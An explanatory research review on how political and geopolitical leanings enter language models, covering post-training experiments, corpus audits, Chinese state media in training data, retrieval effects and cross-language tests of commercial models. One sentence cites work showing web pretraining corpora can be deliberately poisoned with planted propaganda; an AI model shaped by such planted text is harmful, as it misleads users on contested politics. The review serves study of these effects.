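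Some amplification is expected when the score counts only the most probable answer. A model that learned the 60–40 split perfectly on every question would choose the Democrats' answer every time and score 1. When Liu and colleagues scored the full probabilities instead, amplification fell, most of all for instruction tuning, but did not disappear.

The next table gives average amplification on the party questions, in percentage points, for questions that the training covered in other wording.

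| Path | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 13.8 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| Then DPO | 17.9 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| Then GRPO | 11.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
| Then DPO, then GRPO | 0.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Then GRPO, then DPO | 17.3 | 17.6 | 8.1 |

The order of DPO and GRPO matters. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its eight sampled answers seldom differ, which leaves GRPO little to learn from. If that is right, the scores for DPO followed by GRPO are low because GRPO had little effect, and they are not evidence of even-handedness.

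On questions the training had not covered, the models still leaned towards the group with more examples, but usually less than the data did. Asking the models to reason before answering also removed most of the amplification, but not the leaning.

It is less certain that the models learned political opinions. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the effect of the mixture mostly reversed, so that more Democratic data made the answers less Democratic. The options in these surveys run from one end of a scale to the other, and the models had apparently learned to prefer certain option numbers. The experiment still provides evidence about how each method strengthens or preserves a learned habit, but the habit may have been partly that preference.

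### Undoing a leaning

Liu and colleagues then deliberately gave Llama a political leaning and tried to remove it. They made eleven instruction-tuned versions, from wholly Republican to wholly Democratic, and trained each one further on every mixture.

A second round of instruction tuning brought every model, whatever its starting point, to agree equally with both parties at some mixture between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, as the formula predicts. After DPO with 60 per cent Democratic preferences, the wholly Republican model still leaned Republican. It was roughly neutral at 70 per cent and leaned Democratic only from 80 per cent. GRPO did not remove this model's Republican leaning even when it rewarded only Democratic answers, presumably because the model almost never gave any.

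A leaning that DPO has reversed may also still be present in the model. Liu and colleagues took models that had switched from Republican to Democratic answers and halved the weight changes from the final training step. When DPO had caused the switch, 94 per cent of the Democratic answers reverted to Republican ones, compared with 38 per cent when a second round of instruction tuning had caused it. Two models with the same score can therefore differ in how easily an earlier leaning returns, and a test of the finished models would not reveal this.

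Both groups used very different learning rates for the methods they compared. The learning rate sets the size of each update, so the larger changes from instruction tuning may not mean that it is the stronger method. Liu and colleagues' rate for instruction tuning was 40 times their rate for DPO and GRPO. Bhatia and colleagues' rate for DPO was 20 times their rate for PPO and SimPO, and their rate for instruction tuning was higher still. Except for PPO after Alpaca, the methods with higher rates changed the models most. Bhatia and colleagues report varying β and SimPO's margin, but not the learning rate. Their settings follow common practice, so the results may describe ordinary post-training well, but they are weaker evidence that the objectives themselves caused the differences.

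### Inheritance through distillation

Developers often train a model on answers written by another model, which is called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether distillation passes on a leaning when the answers have nothing to do with politics. They used pairs of Llama models with opposite leanings as teachers. Each teacher answered 5,000 questions from one of three standard tests, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They trained three smaller base models on the answers and measured the gap in agreement between students of opposite teachers.

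The average gap was small for every student. On the questions that the teachers' training had covered, the teachers differed by 62.8 percentage points and the students by 3.6, 1.5 and 5.6. Changing only the random seed in the main experiments typically moved agreement scores by 1 to 8 points, so any single gap of this size could be noise. The result is credible because the average gap was positive for every type of teacher, every student and every set of questions.

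Liu and colleagues argue that the students did not just inherit a preference for certain option numbers, because the leaning also passed through lettered options and free-form mathematics. This is reasonable, but mathematical answers are full of digits and the opinion questions used numbered options, so the mathematics could still have passed on a number preference. Testing the students with the options reversed would help to settle this.

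Inheritance of this kind would make the source of a leaning harder to find. The answers in WildChat and Alpaca came from OpenAI's models, and a developer in any country can use them. A leaning could then enter during instruction tuning even if none of the examples were about politics, so searching the data for political text would miss it. The leaning might also have more to do with the nationality of the teacher's developer than that of the student's. However, the effect was weak here, so it is unlikely to explain a shift as large as Qwen's.

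### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

The controlled runs are much simpler than commercial post-training, but Olmo 3's public checkpoints allow a check on a full pipeline. Researchers have used them to rank the values of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model after each stage. They used 43,960 requests, each forcing an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as luxury or sensitivity to trauma. A second model rated how far each answer favoured either value. The researchers fitted a score sᵢ to each value i so that the probability of value i winning against value j is σ(sᵢ − sⱼ).

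This model's ranking of values changed most during instruction tuning on chat data and during preference optimization with DPO. It changed less during an earlier round of instruction tuning on reasoning, and least during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only checkable answers. Instruction tuning moved safety-related values up the ranking, and DPO moved them down again.

Refusals complicate the interpretation because, for many values, a refusal counts as the most favourable answer. Respect for intellectual property, for example, may mean declining to reproduce a text. A model that becomes more likely to refuse will therefore seem to have changed dozens of values at once. When the researchers rebuilt the test with requests and model answers that avoid refusals, the changes were still correlated with refusal, but less strongly. A general tendency towards caution seems to explain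 much of the change.

They also tried to predict the changes from the training data alone. They estimated the direction each example would push the model, using gradients, activations or a separate text-embedding model, and compared it with a direction representing each value. The predicted rankings mostly correlated with the real ones. Activations worked better for DPO and text embeddings for instruction tuning, and using only 1 per cent of a dataset gave similar predictions. The researchers still consider the results somewhat inconclusive, because much of the success may come from predicting caution in general.

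A preference dataset meant to teach harmlessness made Olmo 3 less safe because the preferred answers, though safer than the rejected ones, were less safe than what the model would have written itself. Similarly, if the preferred answer in a geopolitical dataset is still nationalistic, but less so than the rejected one, training on the pair could make an even-handed model more nationalistic.

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a larger model from the same family, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, whose bias towards harmless options stayed flat through instruction tuning and jumped at DPO. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because they come from different tests on models of different sizes, but neither supports the idea that instruction tuning fully determines a model's dispositions. The Think version of the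 32B model went through the same sequence of stages but never acquired the bias. Its preference pairs compared stronger with weaker reasoning, while the Instruct model's pairs compared chat answers. This agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' explanation that the effect of preference optimization depends on what the preferred and rejected answers differ on.

The stage-by-stage test closest to geopolitics measures stereotypes. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports how often OLMo 2 1B assigns the higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences, where 0.5 is neutral. For nationality, the score was 0.565 after instruction tuning, 0.579 after DPO, and between 0.569 and 0.583 during reinforcement learning. Preference optimization barely changed the score, but a model can show stereotypes about foreigners without favouring one government over another. Researchers have used the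 same design to study other behaviours, including flattery of the user (*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2026) and policy stances (Ceron and colleagues).

### From domestic opinion to countries

The finding that probably applies best to other models is that a training stage changes a leaning when its data carry a signal about the subject. Ordinary preference data may contain few pairs of answers that differ over which country is in the right. If so, preference optimization would leave a country preference much as instruction tuning had set it. A Chinese developer that follows the rules on "core socialist values" might well write pairs that do differ on this, and DPO or RLHF could then create the preference by itself. Payne's hypothesis that RLHF restrained GPT-5.2 likewise depends on whether OpenAI's raters saw and preferred more peaceful answers.

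Other findings may carry over less well. American survey questions have two well-defined camps, and Liu and colleagues trained on thousands of examples about them. A real instruction set may mention a border dispute only a handful of times, so a model's preference for a country could depend much more on associations from pretraining. Neither group varied the pretraining corpus, and Bhatia and colleagues explicitly left pretraining out of their study. Refusals will probably be a bigger problem in geopolitics, because a model that declines to discuss Taiwan would count as neutral on a scale of support and opposition.

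The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could test Olmo 3's base, instruction-tuned, DPO and final checkpoints on Bladon and Bent's 79 scenarios without training anything. This would show at which stage any shift appears in one American pipeline, though not in Alibaba's. For Qwen, they could train the base model on judgements about countries in known proportions, as Liu and colleagues did with parties, and use the same learning rate for each method in at least some runs. Bladon and Bent's scoring would suit these tests well because it cancels out any preference for an option's position.

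## Political content of the training data and its match with the model

Testing checkpoints can show when a leaning appears, but not which text it came from. In a corpus audit, researchers sample the training data, classify the documents by political position, measure the model's position on the same issues, and calculate how closely the two agree. If a model learned its leanings from a corpus, they should match the corpus, but they may also match if it learned them somewhere else.

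### How an audit works

Ceron and colleagues audited six English-language datasets. Four are Olmo 3's pretraining, midtraining, instruction-tuning and preference data. The other two are RefinedWeb, a web corpus used to pretrain Falcon 2, and the Pile, an older mixed corpus used to pretrain Pythia.

They first used two language models to classify a random sample of documents from each dataset as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, political documents made up 5.4 per cent of the pretraining datasets and 2.46 per cent of the post-training ones. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, with ratios between 1.66 and 2.55 in the pretraining data and a ratio of 6.28 in the instruction-tuning data.

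These proportions are rough. On about 2,900 American news articles that people had labelled, each classifier found only half of the left-leaning articles but about 70 per cent of the right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher. Each also labelled about a tenth of the neutral articles as political. At that rate, false positives would outnumber the real political documents in a corpus that is about 95 per cent neutral. The problem is probably less severe here, because most neutral documents in these corpora are about subjects like programming or sport and are easier to recognize as neutral.

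As a check that doesn't require classifying each document, Ceron and colleagues counted how many documents came from news outlets with a known political lean. Left-leaning outlets supplied between 80 and 86 per cent of the matched documents, but they also made up 79 per cent of the outlets on the list (74 of 94). When an earlier version of the audit corrected for this imbalance, the left's share fell to between 59 and 65 per cent. The lean to the left therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain.

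The second step is to measure stances on eight policy issues: environmental protection, the welfare state, a liberal society, open foreign policy, free-market economics, fiscal restraint, law and order, and limits on migration. The stance of a dataset on an issue is

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents),

which runs from −1 to +1. The model's stance comes from the 239 policy statements, with the numbers of agreeing and disagreeing answers in place of documents. Statements that the model answers consistently get more weight.

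Ceron and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the two sets of eight numbers. In Olmo 3, it was 0.91 to 0.92 for the base model and 0.96 after instruction tuning, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. They infer that pretraining plays the primary role, because the base model already shows the match and later stages seldom change which side the model takes. They acknowledge that a correlation does not establish causation, and that their results cannot fully distinguish a reinforced bias from more consistent answers as effects of post-training.

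### Foreign policy

Only one of the eight issues is about international affairs. Ceron and colleagues define an open foreign policy as support for international cooperation, trade, alliances and global institutions. The following counts are for OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3. Ceron and colleagues report very similar patterns for the two models.

| Dataset | Documents in support | Documents opposed | Stance |
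|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 pretraining | 859 | 534 | +0.23 |
| OLMo 2 midtraining | 1,124 | 597 | +0.31 |
| RefinedWeb | 475 | 307 | +0.21 |
| The Pile | 792 | 559 | +0.17 |
| OLMo 2 instruction tuning | 72 | 12 | +0.71 |
| OLMo 2 preference data | 373 | 96 | +0.59 |

All six datasets favour openness, but the post-training data favour it much more strongly. For Olmo 3, the difference from the pretraining data was also significant for the instruction-tuning data, but not for the preference data. If a model became more supportive of international cooperation after instruction tuning, these data could be the reason, although only 84 of the sampled OLMo 2 documents took a side.

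Even the direction of the pretraining stance is uncertain. In the earlier version of the audit, which used a different classifier, the pretraining documents on balance opposed an open foreign policy, while the base models supported it. This was the only issue on which the base models and their corpora disagreed. Ceron and colleagues checked the material by hand and found a likely reason. The statements put to the models were mostly about the European Union, whereas the documents were about subjects such as the Middle East, the war in Ukraine, American trade policy and China's influence. Any match or mismatch on this issue therefore comes from comparing opinions about different subjects.

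The category also leaves out which country a document favours. An article calling for a stronger alliance with Japan to contain China and one calling for closer trade with China would presumably both count as support for openness. A model could therefore match its corpus perfectly on open foreign policy and still have learned its preference for or against China elsewhere.

### What the correlations leave open

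Correlation does not measure how strong the stances are. If post-training made every stance five times as strong, the correlation with the corpus would stay the same. This matters here because the base models' stances were weak and inconsistent, and became much stronger after post-training, a change that a user would notice.

Each correlation is also based on only eight points. The approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.57 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.91 and 0.79 to 0.99 for one of 0.96, so the apparent improvement after instruction tuning could easily be noise.

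The eight issues aren't very informative as separate tests either, because four of the policies are associated with the left and four with the right. Based on the published counts, the stances of a hypothetical model that fully supported the left-associated policies and fully opposed the right-associated ones would correlate at 0.93 with those in OLMo 2's main pretraining corpus. The earlier version reported a correlation of 0.88 between the real base model and that corpus. A high correlation therefore shows little more than that the corpus and the model both lean left.

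Nor does it show which corpus the model learned from. The pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, despite having different sources and filters. If a model M has a correlation r(M,A) with corpus A, and corpora A and B have a correlation r(A,B), then r(M,B) must lie within

r(M,A) · r(A,B) ± √[(1 − r(M,A)²)(1 − r(A,B)²)].

If a model's correlation with its own corpus is 0.91, and that corpus's correlation with a second corpus is 0.96, then the model's correlation with the second corpus must be between 0.76 and 0.99, even if the model was not trained on any of it. Almost any of these corpora would match almost any left-leaning model.

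The same problem arises between training stages. The counts for OLMo 2 imply a correlation of 0.93 between the stances in its pretraining and instruction-tuning data. When both stages lean the same way, the match would look much the same whether a model learned its stances from either stage or from both. The inference that pretraining is the main source of these stances may well be right for domestic politics, since the base models already take the same sides, if weakly. But that evidence comes from testing the base models, and the match with the corpus adds little to it.

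### Thirty-two court cases

An audit with more questions avoids some of these problems. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. They searched five public corpora for documents containing keywords from each case. Llama 3 70B rated each document from 1 (strongly against the court's decision) to 5 (strongly in favour). The researchers then compared the average ratings with the answers of eight chat models.

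Two versions of OLMo correlated with Dolma, the corpus they were trained on, at 0.57 and 0.63. These correlations are lower than those of Ceron and colleagues, but they are based on four times as many data points. However, six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma and two other web corpora, whether or not they had been trained on them. One of the six was GPT-4o, whose training data are not public. The rating method may also have inflated the matches, because Llama 3 70B both rated the documents and was one of the eight models tested. If its ratings of ambiguous documents reflected its own opinions, they would make a corpus look more like Llama 3 70B and any model with similar opinions.

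Xu and colleagues point out that a larger correlation is not necessarily a better match, because two correlations with the same model are not independent. They use Williams's test, which accounts for how strongly the two sources being compared correlate with each other. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with its nearest public corpus and at 0.48 with the opinions of Democratic voters, a difference that was not significant. With only eight issues and two corpora that correlate at 0.96, the test could distinguish a correlation of 0.91 with the model from one of about 0.80, but not from one closer to 0.91.

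Xu and colleagues also looked for a match with OLMo's post-training data and found none. This is only weak evidence against post-training as the source of the model's opinions, because they found relevant documents in the instruction-tuning data for only 15 of the 32 cases, and in the preference data for only 10. All eight models had been through post-training, so the study cannot show whether their opinions were present before it.

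### Data that could separate the stages

An audit could separate the effects of pretraining and post-training if the data for the two stages leaned in opposite directions. Suppose the pretraining corpus were mostly favourable to China and the instruction-tuning data mostly unfavourable. If the base model favoured China and the tuned model did not, that would suggest that each stage had an effect. If the tuned model still favoured China, pretraining would be the better explanation. Researchers could search Olmo 3's public data for issues on which the stages differ in this way before testing its checkpoints, or create the difference themselves, as Liu and colleagues did with their mixtures of party opinion.

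Comparing differences would also help. Let C(A,i) be the stance of corpus A on issue i and D(A,i) the stance of a base model trained on it. Instead of correlating C with D, researchers could correlate

C(A,i) − C(B,i) with D(A,i) − D(B,i)

across many issues. This subtracts whatever the two corpora have in common, including the general lean to the left. If a model learns from the particular corpus it was trained on, the remaining differences should still match. The models would need similar sizes and training methods, and the corpora would have to differ by more than the classifier's errors.

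An audit of geopolitical content should treat countries as the issues. It could count favourable and unfavourable documents about each of the eight countries in Bladon and Bent's scenarios, separately for each training stage, and compare the counts with the model's preferences at each checkpoint. Qwen cannot be audited this way because its training data are not public. The audits described here also used mostly English text, which would be a poor guide to a model trained heavily on Chinese text.

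### State media in different languages

Governments supply very different shares of the text in different languages, which provides some of the variation that English corpora lack. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured these shares by searching FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large public corpora of filtered web pages, for the websites of outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control the media. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. About half are copies of the same page from different crawls, which Li and colleagues keep because a model trained on the corpora would be trained on the copies too.

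| Language | State media as a share of all web pages | Share of those pages from government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The rest come from editorially independent public broadcasters or from outlets without a rating. The figures combine all governments' outlets, so the Uyghur share does not show how much of the text presents Beijing's view. Radio Free Asia, which the United States government funds, also publishes in Uyghur.

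A high share can be a small amount of text. The Uyghur figure represents about 30,000 pages, while 0.2 per cent of the Chinese pages is roughly a million. It is unclear whether the share or the amount matters more for what a model learns. The Chinese figure probably understates state influence, because it counts only pages on the outlets' own websites. The study of Chinese state-controlled media matches the text itself, so it can also find copies elsewhere.

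In English, government-controlled outlets accounted for 39 per cent of state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. The recent jump happened mainly because independent broadcasters blocked web crawlers. State media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of English pages over the same period, so the share of English pages from controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent.

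The articles contain opposing positions that a model could learn. Li and colleagues extracted claims from about 269,000 Russian and Ukrainian articles. In English, one Russian outlet reported that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian outlet reported that Russia "annexed" it. They also had a language model classify English articles on Crimea as Russian or Ukrainian by answering yes-or-no questions. Its most common question, used for 94 per cent of the articles, was whether the article described Crimea as part of Russia.

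The English collection has about 216,000 Russian articles and 4,000 Ukrainian ones, and in most topics related to Crimea at least 95 per cent of the extracted claims are Russian. The numbers are much closer in the two countries' own languages, at 31,000 and 18,000. A model might therefore learn more of Russia's position from English state media than one would expect, but its training data would also include material about Crimea from private newspapers, encyclopedias and forums, which WorldStateMedia leaves out. Li and colleagues did not train a model on the articles, so state media remain a possible source of a disposition, not one that any model has been shown to acquire it from.

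### Answers that come from retrieved text

State media can also influence an answer without any training. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. Li and colleagues tested this with the 251 territorial disputes earlier used to compare BLOOM with BLOOMZ. They asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which country each territory belongs to, and varied the articles the models received.

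In one condition, each question retrieved articles only from the state media of the country matching its language, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian. In the other, every question about a territory retrieved articles from all the claimants' state media. Li and colleagues also compared the outlets' English articles with those in other languages.

The bias score, calculated as in the BLOOM comparison, was highest when only one country's English articles were retrieved for each question. It exceeded 100 per cent for Llama and Cohere's Command-R, meaning that they named the controlling country more than twice as often in its own language as in its rivals' languages. English articles aimed at foreigners may be more one-sided, or the models may accept claims in English more readily. Li and colleagues leave it to later work to distinguish between these explanations. Combining the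 claimants' media made every model less biased and more consistent across languages, but not more accurate. Agreement with a reference list based on Wikipedia was lowest in this condition.

Each model's weights were the same in all conditions, so the differences between them came from the retrieved articles. Training still matters because it determines how much a model relies on what it retrieves. Li and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer ones may be more careful with such sources.

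Retrieval could therefore also explain any leaning found in a product that searches the web. A chatbot that repeats a government's account of a border dispute may have learned it in pretraining or post-training, or may have just retrieved it from a web page. Researchers can check by turning search off or by giving every model the same documents. Retrieval cannot explain the shift that Bladon and Bent found in Qwen, because their prompts contained only the scenario and instructions.

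## Chinese state media in the training data

WorldStateMedia shows that web corpora contain a lot of state media text, but not whether training on it changes a model's answers. Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for evidence of both, mainly for China, in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026). They concluded that government control of the media already influences commercial models through their training data, whereas Bladon and Bent concluded in the same month that geopolitical bias comes from post-training.

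The argument rests on six studies. In two, researchers looked for Chinese state text in training data; in one, they trained a small model on such text; and in three, they compared commercial models' answers in different languages.

### State phrasing in an open corpus

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues began with CulturaX, a public corpus of web pages that includes about 189 million documents in Chinese. They compared these documents with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains about 530,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other contains about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

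The researchers scored how much each pair of documents overlapped in five-word sequences, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 per cent of the pairs involved copying, either of one document from the other or of both from a common source, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

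About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. The rate was similar for pages that mentioned football or the weather. For pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, it ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 per cent, depending on the keyword. A model trained on this corpus would therefore be exposed to state phrasing much more often in text about Chinese politics than in Chinese text as a whole.

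Most matching documents share only some passages with an official article, and many are web pages that combine several unrelated items, so the state's share of the words must be lower than its share of the documents. A page that quotes an official statement to criticize it could also match.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. That is about 0.2 per cent of all the Chinese documents, close to the share that WorldStateMedia found by searching for state outlets' own websites in a different corpus. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), a university summary of the research, co-author Brandon Stewart explains that the rest is recirculated, with the same wording passing through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary text. Excluding official websites from a corpus would therefore leave most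 of the matching documents in. Waight and colleagues think governments have so far influenced models unintentionally, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that web corpora are also open to deliberately planted text.

The study's best-known figure is that documents matching state-coordinated text are about 41 times as common as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is uneven because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but counts Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues matched Wikipedia articles the same way, they found overlap in 0.13 per cent of the documents. By that fairer measure, state-coordinated text is about 12 times as common as Wikipedia text. They report this in their supplement, but use the figure of 41 in *State media control impacts the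 output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their Good Authority article for a general audience.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

Companies may filter such text out of their own corpora. Models memorize some of their training text, especially text that appears often, so Waight and colleagues checked for filtering by testing what five commercial models had memorized. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases characteristic of state-coordinated media and about as many characteristic of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorized if the model's continuation nearly matched the real ending.

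The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for the general phrases.

The models completed the state phrases at least as often as the general ones, even though the state phrases were harder to guess. To check how predictable the phrases were, the researchers counted the different ways each ten-word opening continued in a sample of about 9.5 million CulturaX documents. Only one continuation appeared for 44 per cent of the general openings, many of which come from website disclaimers, but for 6 per cent of the state openings. The state phrases were also much rarer in the sample. In another test, using three-sentence passages, Claude 3 Opus finished a Xinhua report on a 2015 interest rate cut almost word for word, with both new rates correct.

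This is good evidence that commercial models trained on state-coordinated text, but it does not show how much, or at which stage of training. Completing a slogan shows only that a model has learned a government's wording, not that it is disposed to favour that government.

### Training a model on state news

To test whether state media text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues used continued pretraining, which gives an existing model more next-token training on additional documents. They chose Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text and therefore probably almost no Chinese state media. They trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text and saved a checkpoint every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000. Each example was at most 512 tokens long.

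Every checkpoint and the original model then received the same instruction tuning on 6,706 examples, mostly in English. This design fits the counterfactual definition of a cause.

Each model answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each retrained model's answers with the original model's and judged which were more favourable to China. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the retrained model's answers about half the time. When the model had been retrained on 6,400 examples of scripted news, GPT-4o picked its answers almost 80 per cent of the time.

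| Text added to Llama 2 | Matched to scripted news by | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web text | Length | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | Topic, year and length | No, a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | | No, a "people's democracy" |

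All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to China, but scripted news had the largest effect. Comparing the model trained on scripted news only with the original Llama 2 would not show why, because the added articles differ from Llama 2's earlier training text in language, genre and subject as well as political slant. The model trained on unscripted articles is a closer comparison, because those articles come from the same newspapers and the researchers paired each one with a scripted article of similar topic and length from the same year. The gap between these two models therefore mostly reflects what is distinctive about scripted articles, such as their slant and repeated official wording.

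The pairing is rough because the topics are as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics". Scripted articles may still contain more about national leaders than the unscripted articles they are paired with, which could explain some of the gap.

Training on general web text also made the answers more favourable, which complicates the argument because Waight and colleagues had removed documents that noticeably overlapped with state-coordinated media from this corpus. In one example, the original model's answer was that Chinese local elections are fair and just "to a certain extent", and after training on web text the answer no longer had that qualification. Censorship could explain this, since it removes criticism from the web, and the researchers count censorship as part of state media control. But people in China may also write more favourably about their own country than people elsewhere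 do. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

The main result held when the researchers rated each answer separately instead of comparing it with the original model's, and when they repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The effect also appeared in other languages, and was larger in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, than in languages such as Spanish and Russian.

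When the researchers translated the instruction-tuning examples into Chinese, scripted news had a smaller effect on the answers. The effect of the corpus therefore depends on the post-training recipe, as in the invented example of two corpora and two recipes. Commercial developers probably do a good deal of post-training in Chinese, so the figure of almost 80 per cent may be too high for their models.

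The experiment also differs from ordinary pretraining in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. State text normally makes up a small part of the corpus, mixed in with other text. In the experiment, it was the only text in the last part of training before instruction tuning, and later training data tends to influence a model more. Llama 2's original training data also contained so little Chinese that the added articles must have made up much of its Chinese text about Chinese politics. The researchers say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training, and they advise caution for that reason in their article for Good Authority. The experiment shows that state text can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in GPT or Claude.

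### The same question in Chinese and English

Outsiders cannot retrain commercial models, but they can change the language of the prompt, as Bladon and Bent did. A leaning that comes from Chinese text should be stronger when the prompt is in Chinese than when it is in English. The same model answers both prompts, so a difference between models cannot explain the result.

Waight and colleagues first tested GPT-3.5 with questions about leaders, institutions and political systems. They translated each answer into the other language so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer came from the Chinese prompt. The research assistants picked the answer that was more favourable to its subject. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 per cent of the time on questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, on other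 questions.

The researchers then used language models as judges, with a similar set of questions. The Chinese prompt produced the answer more favourable to China 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. Correcting for the judges' errors with a sample of human labels changed the results little.

These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer is more favourable, not by how much. The figure would be 100 per cent even if every Chinese answer were only slightly more favourable than its English counterpart. The percentages therefore can't be compared with the shift in log-odds that Bladon and Bent measured in Qwen.

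Answers to Chinese prompts tended to favour Russia and North Korea, though less consistently than they favoured China. They did not consistently favour Britain or the United States, so a general tendency towards positive answers in Chinese would not explain the results. Friendly coverage in Chinese state media might explain the answers about Russia and North Korea, which patriotism among Chinese writers would not obviously explain.

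The gap between the Chinese and English answers doesn't show which are slanted, though, because English is not a neutral baseline. The same gap would appear if Chinese text were even-handed and English text were unusually critical of China, Russia and North Korea.

The researchers' own questions were blunt, including some about whether a named leader was a dictator, so they repeated the test with 952 questions from real users that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Most came from WildChat and the rest from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The researchers estimate that only 1.7 per cent of Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a request about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those requests were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay.

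### Thirty-seven countries

If state media control causes the gap, the gap should also appear in other countries whose governments control the press. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language, so that each country's media probably supply much of the text in that language. They asked 4,941 questions about these countries in both the national language and English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual rating by Reporters Without Borders.

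Answers in a country's national language tended to favour its government more, relative to answers in English, when its press was less free. In countries with a free press, answers in the two languages were similarly favourable, or the English ones were slightly more so. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

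To check whether some languages produce warmer answers about every country, the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages. They mostly did not find the pattern, although answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom favoured China somewhat. Replacing English with Spanish as the baseline did not change the main result, and using Chinese changed it only for Claude 3 Sonnet.

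Differences between countries still limit what the correlation can show. Only six of the 37 countries (India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Turkey and Vietnam) are in the index's lowest category, and some of their languages have little text online. Developers may also do less post-training in those languages, which would affect the models' answers.

Models may also be adapting to a country's laws. *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate …* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. Ten commercial models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism about five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14 per cent for five freer countries. The researchers ran the tests from Australia, where those laws do not apply. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning included references to criminal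 restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in most of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia.

This kind of caution could produce part of the 37-country pattern without any state media in the training data. A model might take a question in Turkmen as a sign that the user lives in Turkmenistan and answer more guardedly than it would in English. Waight and colleagues treated refusals like any other answer, so a refusal to criticize a government could have counted as the more favourable response.

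### Repeating the tests on newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. A companion website, also called *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, repeats the memorization test, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country audit with newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The main findings held. Every newer model was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89 across 38 countries (the original 37 and China).

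According to the website's page *Cross-National Audit*, this version of the country audit excludes any question that a model refused in either language. Outright refusals therefore cannot explain the newer results, though guarded answers still could. The exclusion matters most for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 33.6 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. The questions DeepSeek refused were probably among the most sensitive.

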